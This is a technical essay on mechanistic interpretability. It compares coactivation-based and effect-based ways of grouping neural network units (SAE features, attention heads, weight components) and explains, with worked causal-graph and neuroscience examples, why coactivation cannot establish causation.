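The groups described so far come from recordings of when units fire. To predict what a model would do without those units, we need to know how they affect its output, and units that fire together can affect it differently. Suppose two neurons in a network that reads handwritten digits both fire on a long vertical stroke, but one raises the score for "1" and the other raises the score for "4". Units that never fire together can also have the same effect. For example, one neuron might fire only on sevens with a crossbar and another only on sevens without one, while both raise the score for "7".

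### Grouping the same neurons twice

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, measured both how similarly neurons respond and how similar their effects are in the same networks. They trained 270 networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and kept the 249 that classified at least 80% of the test images correctly. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons between the pixels and the ten output scores, one for each digit.

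Write h_i for the activation of neuron i, y for the list of output scores, and ⟨ ⟩ for an average over images. Their simplest measure of shared response is the size of the covariance:

S_ij = |⟨(h_i − h̄_i)(h_j − h̄_j)⟩|

Its counterpart for shared effect is

S_ij = |⟨(∂y/∂h_i) · (∂y/∂h_j)⟩|

where ∂y/∂h_i is how fast the ten scores change as neuron i's activation changes. Both measures ignore sign, so two neurons that push the scores in exactly opposite directions count as similar.

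In the second hidden layer, the scores are y = Wh + b, so ∂y/∂h_i is neuron i's list of outgoing weights, w_i, and the effect measure simplifies to |w_i · w_j|. This number is the same whatever images we show the network, but the covariance depends on the images and on the weights that lead into the neurons.

Another effect measure is |⟨∂²L/∂h_i∂h_j⟩|, where L is the loss. It is large when the effect of changing one neuron depends on how active the other is, which is probably the most literal sense in which two neurons can act together.

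Lange and colleagues grouped the neurons of every layer using each of eight measures, counting variants. The measures of response mostly agreed with one another, and so did the measures of effect. But groups based on response had little in common with groups based on effect, although the researchers had expected all the groups to be similar. The same split appeared in 500 untrained networks, which is unsurprising because the weights into and out of an untrained neuron are unrelated random numbers. Training reduced the split only slightly, though one might have expected it to align the incoming and outgoing weights.

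They also found that dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, made the groups much more distinct, apparently by turning neurons into near-copies of each other. Removing one near-copy may change nothing because the others still perform the same function, which is a good reason for ablation tests to remove whole groups.

Experiments on small digit classifiers show that units that respond together don't necessarily have the same effect, so researchers have to test for the effect separately. We can't infer from these classifiers how far response and effect diverge in a language model.

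*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) silences a cluster of neurons and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from silencing random clusters. It also calculates the range of the drops across classes, which is the largest minus the smallest. If silencing a cluster lowers accuracy by 3 points on every digit, the range is 0. If the same overall loss falls entirely on sevens, the range is about 30 points, which is much stronger evidence that the cluster has a specific job.

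### Groups of SAE features for countries, words and verbs

Deng, Hu and colleagues ran a more ambitious test on a language model in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Association for Computational Linguistics conference, July 2026). They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and ready-made SAEs with 16,384 features for each layer's residual stream. They wanted to find one group of features for a concept, such as China, and another for a relation, such as "capital city of", and then use the groups to change the model's answers.

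Their prompts gave three examples before the real question. To ask for the capital of China, they stated the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then began a sentence about the capital of China and let the model finish it. From one such prompt they built groups as follows:

1. At each token, take the five most active features in each layer.
2. Link a feature to one in the next layer if the Pearson correlation of their activations across the prompt's tokens is above 0.9.
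3. Remove features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text.
4. Treat each set of features that remains connected as a group.

They then ablated each group and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ_t p(t) ln[p(t)/q(t)]

where p(t) is the probability of token t before the ablation and q(t) the probability after it. D is 0 if nothing changes.

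Typically, only two or three coactive groups per prompt had much effect that this test could detect. The successes below concern this minority.

The effects of that minority were often easy to understand. Before any ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% as the capital of China. After Deng and colleagues ablated the China group, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. The model evidently still represented the request for a capital but not the country. When they ablated the group for capital cities, "Beijing" fell to about 6%, slightly behind "China". On a request to translate "love", ablating the Spanish group made the model repeat the English word.

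To steer the model, they ablated the group for something in the prompt and amplified the group for something else. Amplifying means raising each feature's activation by a fraction α of the highest value it had reached in the original prompts. For example, with the China group off and the Nigeria group up, a question about the language of China should produce the answer "English". They used three sets of questions, covering three facts about each of 10 countries, translations of 11 words into three languages, and five transformations of 8 verbs, such as the past tense or the antonym. Gemma answered all of them correctly without intervention. These are the average rates at which steering produced the intended wrong answer:

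| Change | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation only | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Concept and relation | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The results for countries are impressive, especially in the last row, where two groups from separate prompts have to work together. The researchers also tested steering on questions that had no worked examples and were worded differently from the prompts used to find the groups. Steering would probably have failed on these questions if the groups reflected only a quirk of the original wording.

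For verbs, steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked, even though the list of acceptable synonyms was broad enough to include "destination" for "sink". But steering towards the first letter worked 81% of the time. Deng and colleagues suggest that a group can promote a set of output tokens, such as French words or names of currencies, but that no fixed set of tokens could count as "antonyms". They suspect that attention heads handle such relations.

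The rates are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose α separately for each set of questions and each kind of steering, and reported the success rate at the value that worked best. For countries, concept steering succeeded 96% of the time at α = 0.10, but 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25.

The coactivation step was automatic, but choosing the groups took judgment. The researchers first tried automated descriptions of the features, which were often misleading. None of the groups for Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. For countries, the researchers therefore selected groups by how ablation changed the answers, so the decision that a group stood for China depended partly on its effect. For translation and verbs, one group was not enough, so they combined several that seemed relevant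 and had a strong effect.

### Are the groups better than single features, and are they specific?

Deng and colleagues repeated the steering on the country questions with only one feature for each concept or relation, the one whose ablation changed the probabilities most. This steering succeeded 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both together, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for the full groups.

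Several features work better than one, though one alone produces most of the effect. This doesn't show that coactivation is the best way to choose which features to combine. Testing that would require comparing each group with an equally large set chosen another way, such as the features with the strongest individual effects or random rare features that fire on the same token.

The specificity test better shows whether the groups serve separate functions. The researchers ablated the groups for one set of questions and measured accuracy on all three sets. Within a set, they counted only questions that didn't involve the ablated concept-relation pair.

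| Ablated groups | Accuracy on countries | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The groups for countries and translation are fairly specific, but removing the verb groups damaged answers about countries almost as much as answers about other verbs. The verb groups must therefore contain features the model uses more generally. This fits the steering failures. Most failed attempts to change a verb's relation produced nonsense or irrelevant text, while failed attempts with countries usually produced something close, such as the capital of the wrong country.

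Some failures also suggest that a concept extends beyond its group. When the researchers ablated the group for "fish" and amplified the one for "here", the model sometimes answered with the Spanish or German word for "sea". When they steered from "fish" to "run" in Spanish, it gave a word for "river", which is water that runs. They think other knowledge about water remained active and combined with the new word. These are only a handful of examples, but we would expect them if the correlation threshold had cut off features that are associated with fish but fire in a slightly different pattern.

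The country experiment had similar success rates on the larger Gemma-2-9B (93% for countries, 97% for relations and 92% for both). The method did much worse with transcoders, auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce what a block of neurons does to its input. Steering between translation languages succeeded about 27% of the time with transcoders, after the researchers lowered the correlation threshold to 0.7 and skipped the filter for frequent features. For some prompts, they could ablate almost all the most active transcoder features without changing the answer. They attribute this at least partly to information that the transcoders fail to capture, which a group of transcoder features therefore can't include.

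### Correlation over one short prompt

The links in this study are drawn as arrows from one layer to the next, and their direction shows only the order of the layers. An arrow does not mean that one feature is more general than the other, predicts the other, or has a causal effect on it. The correlation behind each arrow is symmetric, and the researchers ignored the arrows' direction when they looked for connected groups.

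A correlation above 0.9 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is computed over a single prompt. Suppose one feature fires only on the token "China", and a feature in the next layer also fires only there. One list of activations is then a multiple of the other, so their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly each feature fires and whatever the two would do in other texts. In a prompt of 32 tokens, if the second feature also fires on one other token, half as strongly as on "China", the correlation falls to 0.89 and the link disappears.

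For a concept that appears once, the method therefore roughly collects the rare features that fire on that token and almost nowhere else in the prompt. A feature for Chinese history and a feature for a spelling pattern that occurs only in "China" would join the same group. Repetition in the prompts probably helps as well. All four sentences are about capitals but only one is about China, so features for the relation repeat their pattern of activity and features for the country don't.

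The same information can stay in the residual stream and show up in the SAEs of many layers, so a group that runs through nearly the whole model, like the one for China, may partly be one signal recorded many times. This might also explain some of the groups' advantage over single features, since a change at one layer comes too late to affect what earlier layers have already passed to other tokens.

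The steering results hold however the researchers arrived at the groups, because the causal evidence comes from ablating and amplifying them. That evidence supports the claim that each group as a whole affects the output, but it doesn't establish that any two linked features within a group affect each other.

Deng and colleagues also used these interventions to find where in the model the groups act. Eight of the ten country groups began in the first layer, while the relation groups were mostly in the last quarter to half of the network. This fits the model identifying the country early and determining what to output about it later, but the order of layers alone can't confirm that the early groups feed into the late ones.

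### Removing groups of attention heads

The units in a group might be coactive for at least three reasons, which Xu (2026) lists in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*. The units may carry out a function together. Something earlier in the network may drive them all, though each contributes little. Or they may all add a similar bias that the rest of the network has to cancel. Removing the group should do clear damage in the first case, do little in the second, and might help in the third.

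To find out which applies, Xu grouped attention heads in three models with about a billion parameters active per token: OLMo 1B, Pythia 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. The inputs were either 2,000 synthetic sequences that tested copying of repeated patterns or 2,000 passages of natural text. A head counted as active on an input if its largest attention weight was above that head's own median, so every head was active on half the inputs. Two heads were coactive if both had concentrated attention on the same inputs, even if they attended to different tokens. Xu fitted an Ising model to these patterns, then grouped the heads by spectral clustering on the sizes of the couplings.

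The test, which Xu calls closure, zeroes the outputs of one chosen group and compares the damage with that from five random sets of the same number of heads. The comparison uses a z-score:

z = (change from the group − mean change from the random sets) / standard deviation across the random sets

Xu computed it for the loss, accuracy and the target logit, which is the score the model gives the correct token before converting scores into probabilities. A group that matters should raise the loss and lower accuracy and the target logit.

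| Model and text | Heads in group | Change in loss: group | Change in loss: random sets | z for loss | z for accuracy | z for target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.8 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.1 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 2.0 | −9.9 | −52.5 |
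| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.6 | −0.2 | −3.0 |

Xu counts the four tests on OLMo and Pythia as passes, one of them weak, and the test on OLMoE as a failure. The passes vary widely. The clearest is OLMo on natural text, where removing ten heads cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while removing any of the random sets of heads slightly reduced the loss. The 25 heads in Pythia were spread over seven layers, and Xu considers them too diffuse to call a circuit.

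The z-scores make the differences look larger than they are. OLMo's group raised the loss more on synthetic text than on natural text, yet its z-score was 20 times smaller on synthetic text. The random sets varied much less on natural text, so Xu divided by a much smaller standard deviation there.

With five random sets, that number is a rough estimate. If we allow for this and assume a normal distribution, each of the three z-scores near 2 for loss would come up by luck about 7% to 9% of the time. Even without assuming a normal distribution, a group no different from the random sets has one chance in six of doing more damage than any of the five. The chosen group raised the loss more than any of the five in every pass, which would happen by luck about once in 1,300 times if the four tests were independent. Together the passes are fairly good evidence that the groups were not ordinary sets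 of heads, but the narrow ones would be weak evidence on their own.

The large margins on natural text may also reflect which layers the heads came from. In the synthetic tests, Xu drew the random heads from the same layers as the group, but the general protocol, which apparently applied to natural text, draws them from the whole model. OLMo's group came entirely from the first two layers and Pythia's from the first four, and early heads may matter more because everything later depends on them. Wang's tests on GPT-Neo, described earlier, give reason for caution, since random groups from the same layers did almost as much damage as the chosen one.

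### What the loss and the logit measure

Pythia on natural text gave a puzzling result. The loss hardly moved, but the target logit fell from 12.19 to 9.19. Xu reads this as a sign that the group matters and that later layers partly make up for its absence. There is a simpler possibility. For a target token t, with a logit z_k for each token k, the loss is

loss = −z_t + ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

If every logit falls by 3, the two terms change by equal and opposite amounts and the probabilities stay the same. In Pythia, the first term rose by 3.00 and the loss by 0.05, so the second term fell by 2.95 on average. Nearly all of the drop in the target logit was therefore matched by a drop in the other logits. This makes the z-score of −52.5 weak evidence of damage to the predictions. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the group matters.

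The synthetic test on OLMo has a more basic problem. Before any ablation, the model picked the right token in only 20 of 2,000 sequences (1%). Afterwards it was right in 5. Its initial loss was 9.47, not much better than the 10.8 it would get by giving equal probability to each of about 50,000 tokens. After the ablation, the loss was 11.33, which is worse than equal guessing. Removing the group's five heads clearly affected the output, and did slightly more damage than removing all 16 heads in the layer. But it's hard to say that these heads carry out pattern copying when the model barely did any before the ablation.

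Xu also used existing labels for the heads, based on which positions they attend to. The clustering itself ignored them. But Xu chose the number of clusters that best matched the labels, and then chose a group partly by how many of its labelled heads had the same label. The measure of agreement was the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which checks whether two groupings put the same pairs together and corrects for chance:

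ARI = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The best of these clusterings reached only 0.35. The tests therefore don't show how a typical coactive group would perform, or whether a researcher without labels would have chosen groups that passed. The labels sometimes gave little guidance. For example, only one of the nine heads in Pythia's natural-text group had a definite label.

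Coactive groups of heads also depended heavily on the inputs. In the same model, the groups from synthetic and natural text had little in common (ARI 0.00 to 0.15). Groups found on one kind of text may therefore be a poor guide to what the heads do on another.

### The group that made predictions worse

On natural text, the clusters in OLMoE bore no relation to the labels (ARI 0.006). Xu suspected that the router was the cause. If it sends different kinds of text to different blocks of neurons, attention heads may be coactive in different combinations on each kind, and pooling the text would obscure those combinations. Xu therefore sorted the passages into four sets by how the router had handled them and clustered the heads separately within each set.

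In one set of 637 passages, the ARI rose to 0.19. To check whether splitting the data had caused the rise, Xu randomly divided the same passages into four groups, ten times. The best scores from the ten splits averaged 0.085 and none reached 0.19, which by the usual standards would have made the finding convincing.

But when Xu removed a group of 22 heads found in that set, the loss fell by 0.65 there and by 1.25 on the other passages. Removing random sets of heads also lowered the loss, but by much less. If a group carries out some function for one kind of text, removing it should raise the loss, mostly on that kind of text.

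The result is a little less clear-cut than Xu suggests. On the 637 passages, the target logit fell by 1.52. Xu counts this as another failure, but a fall in the target logit is damage under the paper's own criteria. The loss fell too, so the scores of rival tokens must have fallen even further. Zeroing the heads may just have made the model less confident, which lowers the loss wherever it was confidently wrong. Xu also notes that setting a head's output to zero is a harsh intervention, and that replacing it with its average might have given a different result. Still, there is no sign in the loss or in accuracy that the heads worked together on anything useful for these passages.

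This result shows that a group can pass a careful statistical check and still fail a removal test. It comes from one group in one mixture-of-experts model, so it doesn't establish that coactivation fails in such models generally.

Xu tested heads at earlier stages of training and also found that what a head attended to was a poor guide to its effect at that point. In OLMo, after 2 billion tokens of training, the heads that would eventually attend to the first token didn't yet attend to it more than to others. Removing them still cut accuracy much more than removing the random sets did. In Pythia, after 1 billion tokens, the heads that attend to the previous token already focused very sharply on it, but removing them lowered the loss.

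### Counting when a unit matters

Researchers can build effect into coactivation by counting the inputs for which the model's output depends on both units, rather than the inputs on which both are active. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) does this with weight components. Its method splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one components, W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ. For an input x, component c computes v_c · x and adds that multiple of u_c to the matrix's output.

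The raw activity of a piece is the size of v_c · x, scaled by the length of u_c. Its causal importance is a number g_c between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the piece can be removed on this token without changing the model's output, and 1 means that it can't. An active piece can have an importance of 0. For example, suppose that a piece raises a neuron's input from −3 to −2, and that the neuron outputs 0 for any negative input. The neuron then outputs 0 with or without the piece, so if the piece has no other effect on that token, its importance is 0.

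Testing every piece by ablation on every token would take far too long, so Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to estimate how important each piece is on each token. During training, they remove random or deliberately harmful combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces and penalise any change in the output. They remove pieces in combination because two pieces can sometimes each do the other's job. Removing either one alone then changes nothing, so both look unimportant, but removing both reveals that the model needs at least one.

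To group the pieces, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* treats g as 1 if it is above a small threshold and 0 otherwise, then counts the tokens on which two pieces are both important:

s_ij = Σ_n g_ni g_nj

This has the same form as the coactivation count XᵀX, but with importance in place of activity. The method then merges pieces when that gives a shorter description of which ones matter on each token. Naming one of k groups takes log₂ k bits, and each piece in the group adds a cost α. For two pieces that are important equally often, merging them shortens the description if

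α < [c / (1 − c)] × (log₂ k) / 2

where c is the share of one piece's important tokens on which the other is important too. With 10,000 groups, two pieces that share half their important tokens merge if α is below about 6.6, and two that share 90% merge if it is below about 60. The researcher chooses α, so how often pieces must matter together is still a matter of judgment. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their own analyses, because they could usually interpret the pieces one at a time.

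### Ten ways to group weight components

William Mayner, at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared this kind of coactivation with other measures in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*. Mayner had predicted that coactivation would lose and favoured Fisher cosine, which uses gradients of the output to measure whether two pieces affect it in similar ways. The comparison roughly tested grouping pieces that matter at the same time against grouping pieces that have the same effect.

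The main test used 20 decompositions of small artificial networks whose mechanisms researchers can read from the weights. A second used 27 decompositions in which the correct groups had been planted. Three of the ten measures scored as follows, by ARI against the correct groups:

| Measure | Known mechanisms | Planted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation of importance | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| K-FAC, which combines gradients with input activity | 0.25 | 0.31 |
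| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 0.36 |

On the known mechanisms, coactivation scored an almost perfect 0.99, while Fisher cosine did no better than chance. The 0.99 used the full range of importance values. Reducing them to on or off gave 0.98 with a cut-off of 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.01, the score fell to 0.76, presumably because many pieces that barely mattered were counted as on.

This striking success depends partly on how "mechanism" is defined. In the networks with several layers, pieces belonged to the same mechanism if they dealt with the same input feature. The model should need all of them on just the inputs that contain that feature, which is ideal for coactivation. In another constructed test, Mayner gave pieces independent triggers but identical effects on the output. Coactivation again beat Fisher cosine by a wide margin, because the test counted keeping the pieces separate as correct.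 A researcher looking for everything that promotes a certain answer might prefer to group them.

Coactivation performed at chance on the planted groups. Mayner doesn't count this as a real win for Fisher cosine, because coactivation had failed a check, set in advance, of whether it could tell pairs from the same group apart from other pairs. That is a fair rule for judging the original prediction. But the check requires the correct groups, which nobody has for a real language model. Someone applying coactivation to a new model therefore can't use the check to find out whether their case is like the one where coactivation scores 0.99 or the one where it scores 0.

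Mayner also tried the measures on the four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. Nobody knows the model's true mechanisms, so Mayner tested how well keeping only some of the groups preserved its predictions. He sorted the pieces into 1,024 groups, a number chosen on separate data, and compared the methods across the same range of sizes. On the test sequences, coactivation preserved the predictions better than K-FAC and another gradient-based method. Both gradient-based methods also did worse than a control that ignored the direction of the gradients.

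Ablating groups that contribute to particular behaviours gave the same ranking. In a prompt with an open bracket that the model should close, removing the relevant coactivation groups lowered the log-probability of the closing bracket by 18.3 nats, compared with 4.7 and 5.7 for the groups from the other two methods. (A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.) In another prompt, a businesswoman had returned to something after lunch, and the right continuation was "her". With everything else switched off, the coactivation groups restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability, while the other methods' groups restored almost none.

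However, removing the coactivation groups also did more damage to unrelated text. Groups that simply contained more of the network's important components would also cause more damage when removed, allow better recovery when kept, and have more side effects. The comparison at equal sizes is therefore the stronger evidence for coactivation.

Even that comparison favours coactivation somewhat. The network that estimates importance was trained to predict which pieces can be removed without changing the output, and the test measured how much the output changed when pieces were removed. A measure based on those estimates should therefore do well. Predicting the effect of removal is still useful, but the result doesn't carry over to the groups of SAE features, neurons and attention heads that researchers build from raw activity. None of Mayner's ten measures was plain coactivation of raw activity,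 so we also can't tell from the experiment how much of the success came from using importance instead.

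## Why coactivation cannot show what causes what

Coactivation doesn't show how the units in a group affect one another, and neither does removing the whole group. If two units nearly always fire together, one may drive the other, or something else may drive both. Both cases can produce exactly the same recordings, but silencing one of the units has different results in each.

### One table and three graphs

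Suppose we record units A and B on 100,000 tokens and get these counts:

| | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 8,136 | 2,664 | 10,800 |
| A silent | 2,664 | 86,536 | 89,200 |
| Total | 10,800 | 89,200 | 100,000 |

Each unit fires with probability 0.108. They fire together with probability 0.081, about seven times the chance rate of 0.012, and their phi coefficient is

(0.08136 − 0.108²) / (0.108 × 0.892) ≈ 0.72

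Almost any method based on coactivation would put A and B in the same group.

Three different causal graphs produce this table. An arrow in these graphs means that changing the unit at its tail changes how often the unit at its head fires.

- A ← C → B. A hidden unit C fires on 10% of tokens. A and B each fire with probability 0.9 when C fires and 0.02 when it doesn't, independently of each other.
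- A → B. A fires with probability 0.108. B fires with probability 0.753 when A fires and 0.030 when it doesn't.
- B → A. The same numbers, with A and B swapped.

In the graph with C, the rate for each unit is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108, and the rate for both together is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.02² ≈ 0.081. If A drives B, the rate for both is 0.108 × 0.753, which is also about 0.081. The three graphs give the same values in all four cells, so any score calculated from the table is the same for each. Recording more tokens would only make our estimates of those four numbers more precise.

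Silencing the units does separate the graphs:

| Graph | Rate of B after silencing A | Rate of A after silencing B |
|---|---|---|
| C drives both | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| A drives B | 0.030 | 0.108 |
| B drives A | 0.108 | 0.030 |

Silencing A is enough to show whether A drives B. If A doesn't drive B, we also need to silence B to tell the other two graphs apart.

Looking at the 89,200 tokens on which A was already silent cannot replace the experiments. B fires on 3.0% of those tokens under all three graphs, so treating that figure as the effect of silencing A would predict a large fall in B's rate even where A has no effect on B.

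Real networks can also combine these graphs, for instance if C drives both units and A also affects B. We then can't tell from the table whether A makes B more or less likely to fire. Silencing A changes nothing on tokens where A was already silent, and B fires on 2,664 of those. On the 10,800 tokens where A had fired, B might now fire on anywhere from none to all. B's new rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.027 to 0.135, and the upper end is higher than its original rate.

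Units with unequal frequencies don't escape the problem. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, point out that by Bayes' law

P(a) P(b|a) = P(a, b) = P(b) P(a|b)

so any table for two units fits an arrow in either direction. If we drew an arrow from the broad law feature in the earlier example to the narrow jury feature because of how often each fires, it would stand for generality, not for which feature drives the other.

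*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap with Judea Pearl's ladder of questions. The question on the lowest rung is whether A correlates with B, the next is whether changing A changes B, and the top one is whether B would have been different on a particular input if A had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. Phi provides evidence on the lowest rung, while silencing A provides it on the middle rung.

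Joshi and colleagues use the running example of a model that refuses harmful requests. Activations in some layer may predict refusal very accurately only because an earlier layer encodes something else that affects both those activations and the refusal, as C does for A and B in the graph. They regard claims on the top rung as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a question as simple as whether B would have fired on a given token with A silenced, since researchers can rerun the same prompt with only that change. Their view is fairer for a concept such as sentiment, which researchers may not be able to change without also changing the topic.

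### Common causes and equivalent graphs

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general principle in a book published in 1956, after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), he held that if two events occur together more often than chance would predict, either one causes the other or an earlier event causes both. A falling barometer and a storm occur together because a drop in air pressure causes both. If the barometer is broken and its mercury stays up, that doesn't make the storm any less likely.

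Reichenbach also required a common cause to "screen off" its effects from each other, so that once we know whether C occurred, A tells us nothing more about B:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C)

and the same when C is absent. Our hidden unit does this. When C fires, A and B fire together with probability 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9. When C is silent, the probability is 0.0004, or 0.02 × 0.02. If researchers manage to record C and sort the tokens by whether it fired, the phi between A and B will be zero in both piles. Barring an unlucky cancellation of effects, this rules out a direct arrow between A and B.

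The joint counts for A, B and C don't prove that C is the common cause of A and B, because C could also lie on a path from A to B. Suppose A drives C, which fires with probability 0.833 when A fires and 0.011 when it doesn't, and C then drives B as before. The joint counts are the same as when C drives both A and B.

Verma and Pearl worked out when two causal graphs without loops fit the same observations. The graphs must link the same pairs of units. They must also have arrows colliding at the same places, where a collision means that two units with no link between them both send an arrow to a third. Graphs that meet these conditions are Markov equivalent. With links only between A and C and between C and B, there are four possibilities:

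| Graph | A and B, ignoring C | A and B, with C fixed | B after silencing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ← C → B | coactive | independent | stays at 0.108 |
| A → C → B | coactive | independent | falls to 0.030 |
| A ← C ← B | coactive | independent | stays at 0.108 |
| A → C ← B | independent | usually dependent | unchanged |

Observational data can identify the collider graph but cannot distinguish among the others, even though silencing A has a different effect in one of them.

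Methods that hold other units fixed can create misleading links between units. Suppose A and B fire independently, each on 10% of tokens, and a later unit D fires whenever at least one of them does. Among the tokens on which D fires, A and B have a phi of −0.9, because if A didn't fire, B must have. Partial correlations and Ising couplings hold every other recorded unit fixed, including units that come after the pair, so they can remove a misleading link that comes from a common cause but introduce one like this.

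Even when C comes before both A and B, holding it constant may not remove their correlation, because they may have a second common cause. Suppose two independent units each fire on 10% of tokens, and A and B each fire with probability 0.9 when at least one of these units fires and 0.02 otherwise. If we look only at tokens where one of these units is silent, the other still produces the original table, with a phi of 0.72. A researcher who had recorded only the silent unit would probably mistake this correlation for a direct link between A and B.

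Recording C too coarsely has a similar effect. Suppose half of C's firings are weak and half are strong, and that A and B each fire with probability 0.5 on the weak ones and 0.9 on the strong ones. If the researcher records only whether C fired, A and B will still have a phi of about 0.19 on the tokens where C fired. Researchers who count SAE features as either on or off take this risk with every feature.

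Some units coactivate without a causal link between them because they aren't really separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dartboard with one marked region inside another. Every dart that hits the inner region also hits the outer one, but the first hit doesn't cause the second. SAE features from the same layer can coactivate for a similar reason. The encoder computes them all from a single activation vector, so two features with similar encoder directions will often fire together. Setting one feature's activation to zero doesn't change the other's.

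### The same problem in neuroscience

Coactivation between artificial units corresponds to what neuroscientists call functional connectivity, a statistical dependence between activity in two parts of the brain. They distinguish this from effective connectivity, which is the influence that one part has on the other. Karl Friston organized a review of the field around this distinction. According to an explainer from Serious Science, functional connectivity is easy to measure and suggests that two areas are doing similar things, but it doesn't show how either area influences the other. To estimate effective connectivity, researchers must assume a model of how activity in one area produces activity in another.

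Connectivity estimates can go wrong because neurons share inputs. Kodama and Loparo (2025), in *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals*, give a way to calculate how much input each pair of neurons shares. They write A for the table of connections and call AAᵀ the co-input graph. To avoid confusion with unit A, let W be the table instead, with W_ik for the strength of the connection from neuron k to neuron i. Then

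(WWᵀ)_ij = Σ_k W_ik W_jk

The entry for neurons i and j in the co-input graph is large when they receive similar connections from the same sources, whether or not a synapse joins them. If C connects to A and to B with strength 1 and there are no other connections, the entry for A and B is 1 in the co-input graph and 0 in the weight matrix W.

In the simplest artificial network, coactivation and the co-input graph are the same thing. Take a layer of linear units h = Ws, whose sources s vary independently around zero with variance 1. The covariance of the units is

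E[hhᵀ] = W E[ssᵀ] Wᵀ = WWᵀ

The units in h have no connections to each other, so every correlation between them comes from shared input. The covariance also doesn't determine W. Suppose unit 1 receives only the first source, with weight 5, and unit 2 receives the first and second sources, with weights 3 and 4. Each unit then has variance 25, and their covariance is 15. If the units swap weights, the variances and covariance stay the same.

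Kodama and Loparo simulated 300 neurons, three of them hubs with strong connections to many others, and fitted two models to about a million spikes. One was a standard regression model that predicts each neuron's firing from recent spikes. The other was Neuroformer, a transformer that predicts which neuron will fire next. They then compared the connections that each model implied with the real ones, and did the same for the co-input graphs. These are the squared correlations:

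| Comparison | Regression | Neuroformer |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Co-input graphs | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Both models recovered shared input much better than connections. The three hubs probably helped, since they give the co-input graph a large and simple pattern. The exact values need caution because one of the paper's "squared" correlations is slightly negative, which is impossible for a square. The gap between the rows would remain if the values were ordinary correlations.

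In living brains, the source of the shared input often goes unrecorded. Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015) call this the "common input" problem in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*. Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of a network at once with good enough timing, and estimates of connectivity that ignore the rest are badly biased. Soudry and colleagues propose recording many small parts of the network briefly, one after another.

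In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (2020), Das and Fiete found that recording every neuron doesn't solve the problem. Even with unlimited data from every cell, the methods they studied tended to infer connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but not connected. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) traces the error to a mismatch between how the network works and the statistical model researchers fit to it, a mismatch described there as inevitable in the real world.

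An extreme example makes the mismatch easy to see. Suppose that A and B both equal C², and that C is as often positive as negative. C completely determines both units, and neither affects the other. But C has no linear correlation with either of them, so the partial correlation of A and B with C held fixed is

(1 − 0 × 0) / √[(1 − 0²)(1 − 0²)] = 1

We recorded C perfectly and still got the strongest possible link between two unconnected units, because the formula assumes straight-line relationships. As a remedy, Das and Fiete suggest disturbing the network, for instance with input that suppresses its activity, and recording it far from its usual state. This is a step towards an experiment like silencing A.

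### What a feedforward network settles

Interpretability researchers are in a much better position than neuroscientists because they can record every unit of a trained network, read its weights, and rerun the same text as often as they like. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats a network's computation graph as the full causal graph from its input to its output. On this view, any C that drives both A and B is either in the text or in another part of the network that researchers could record.

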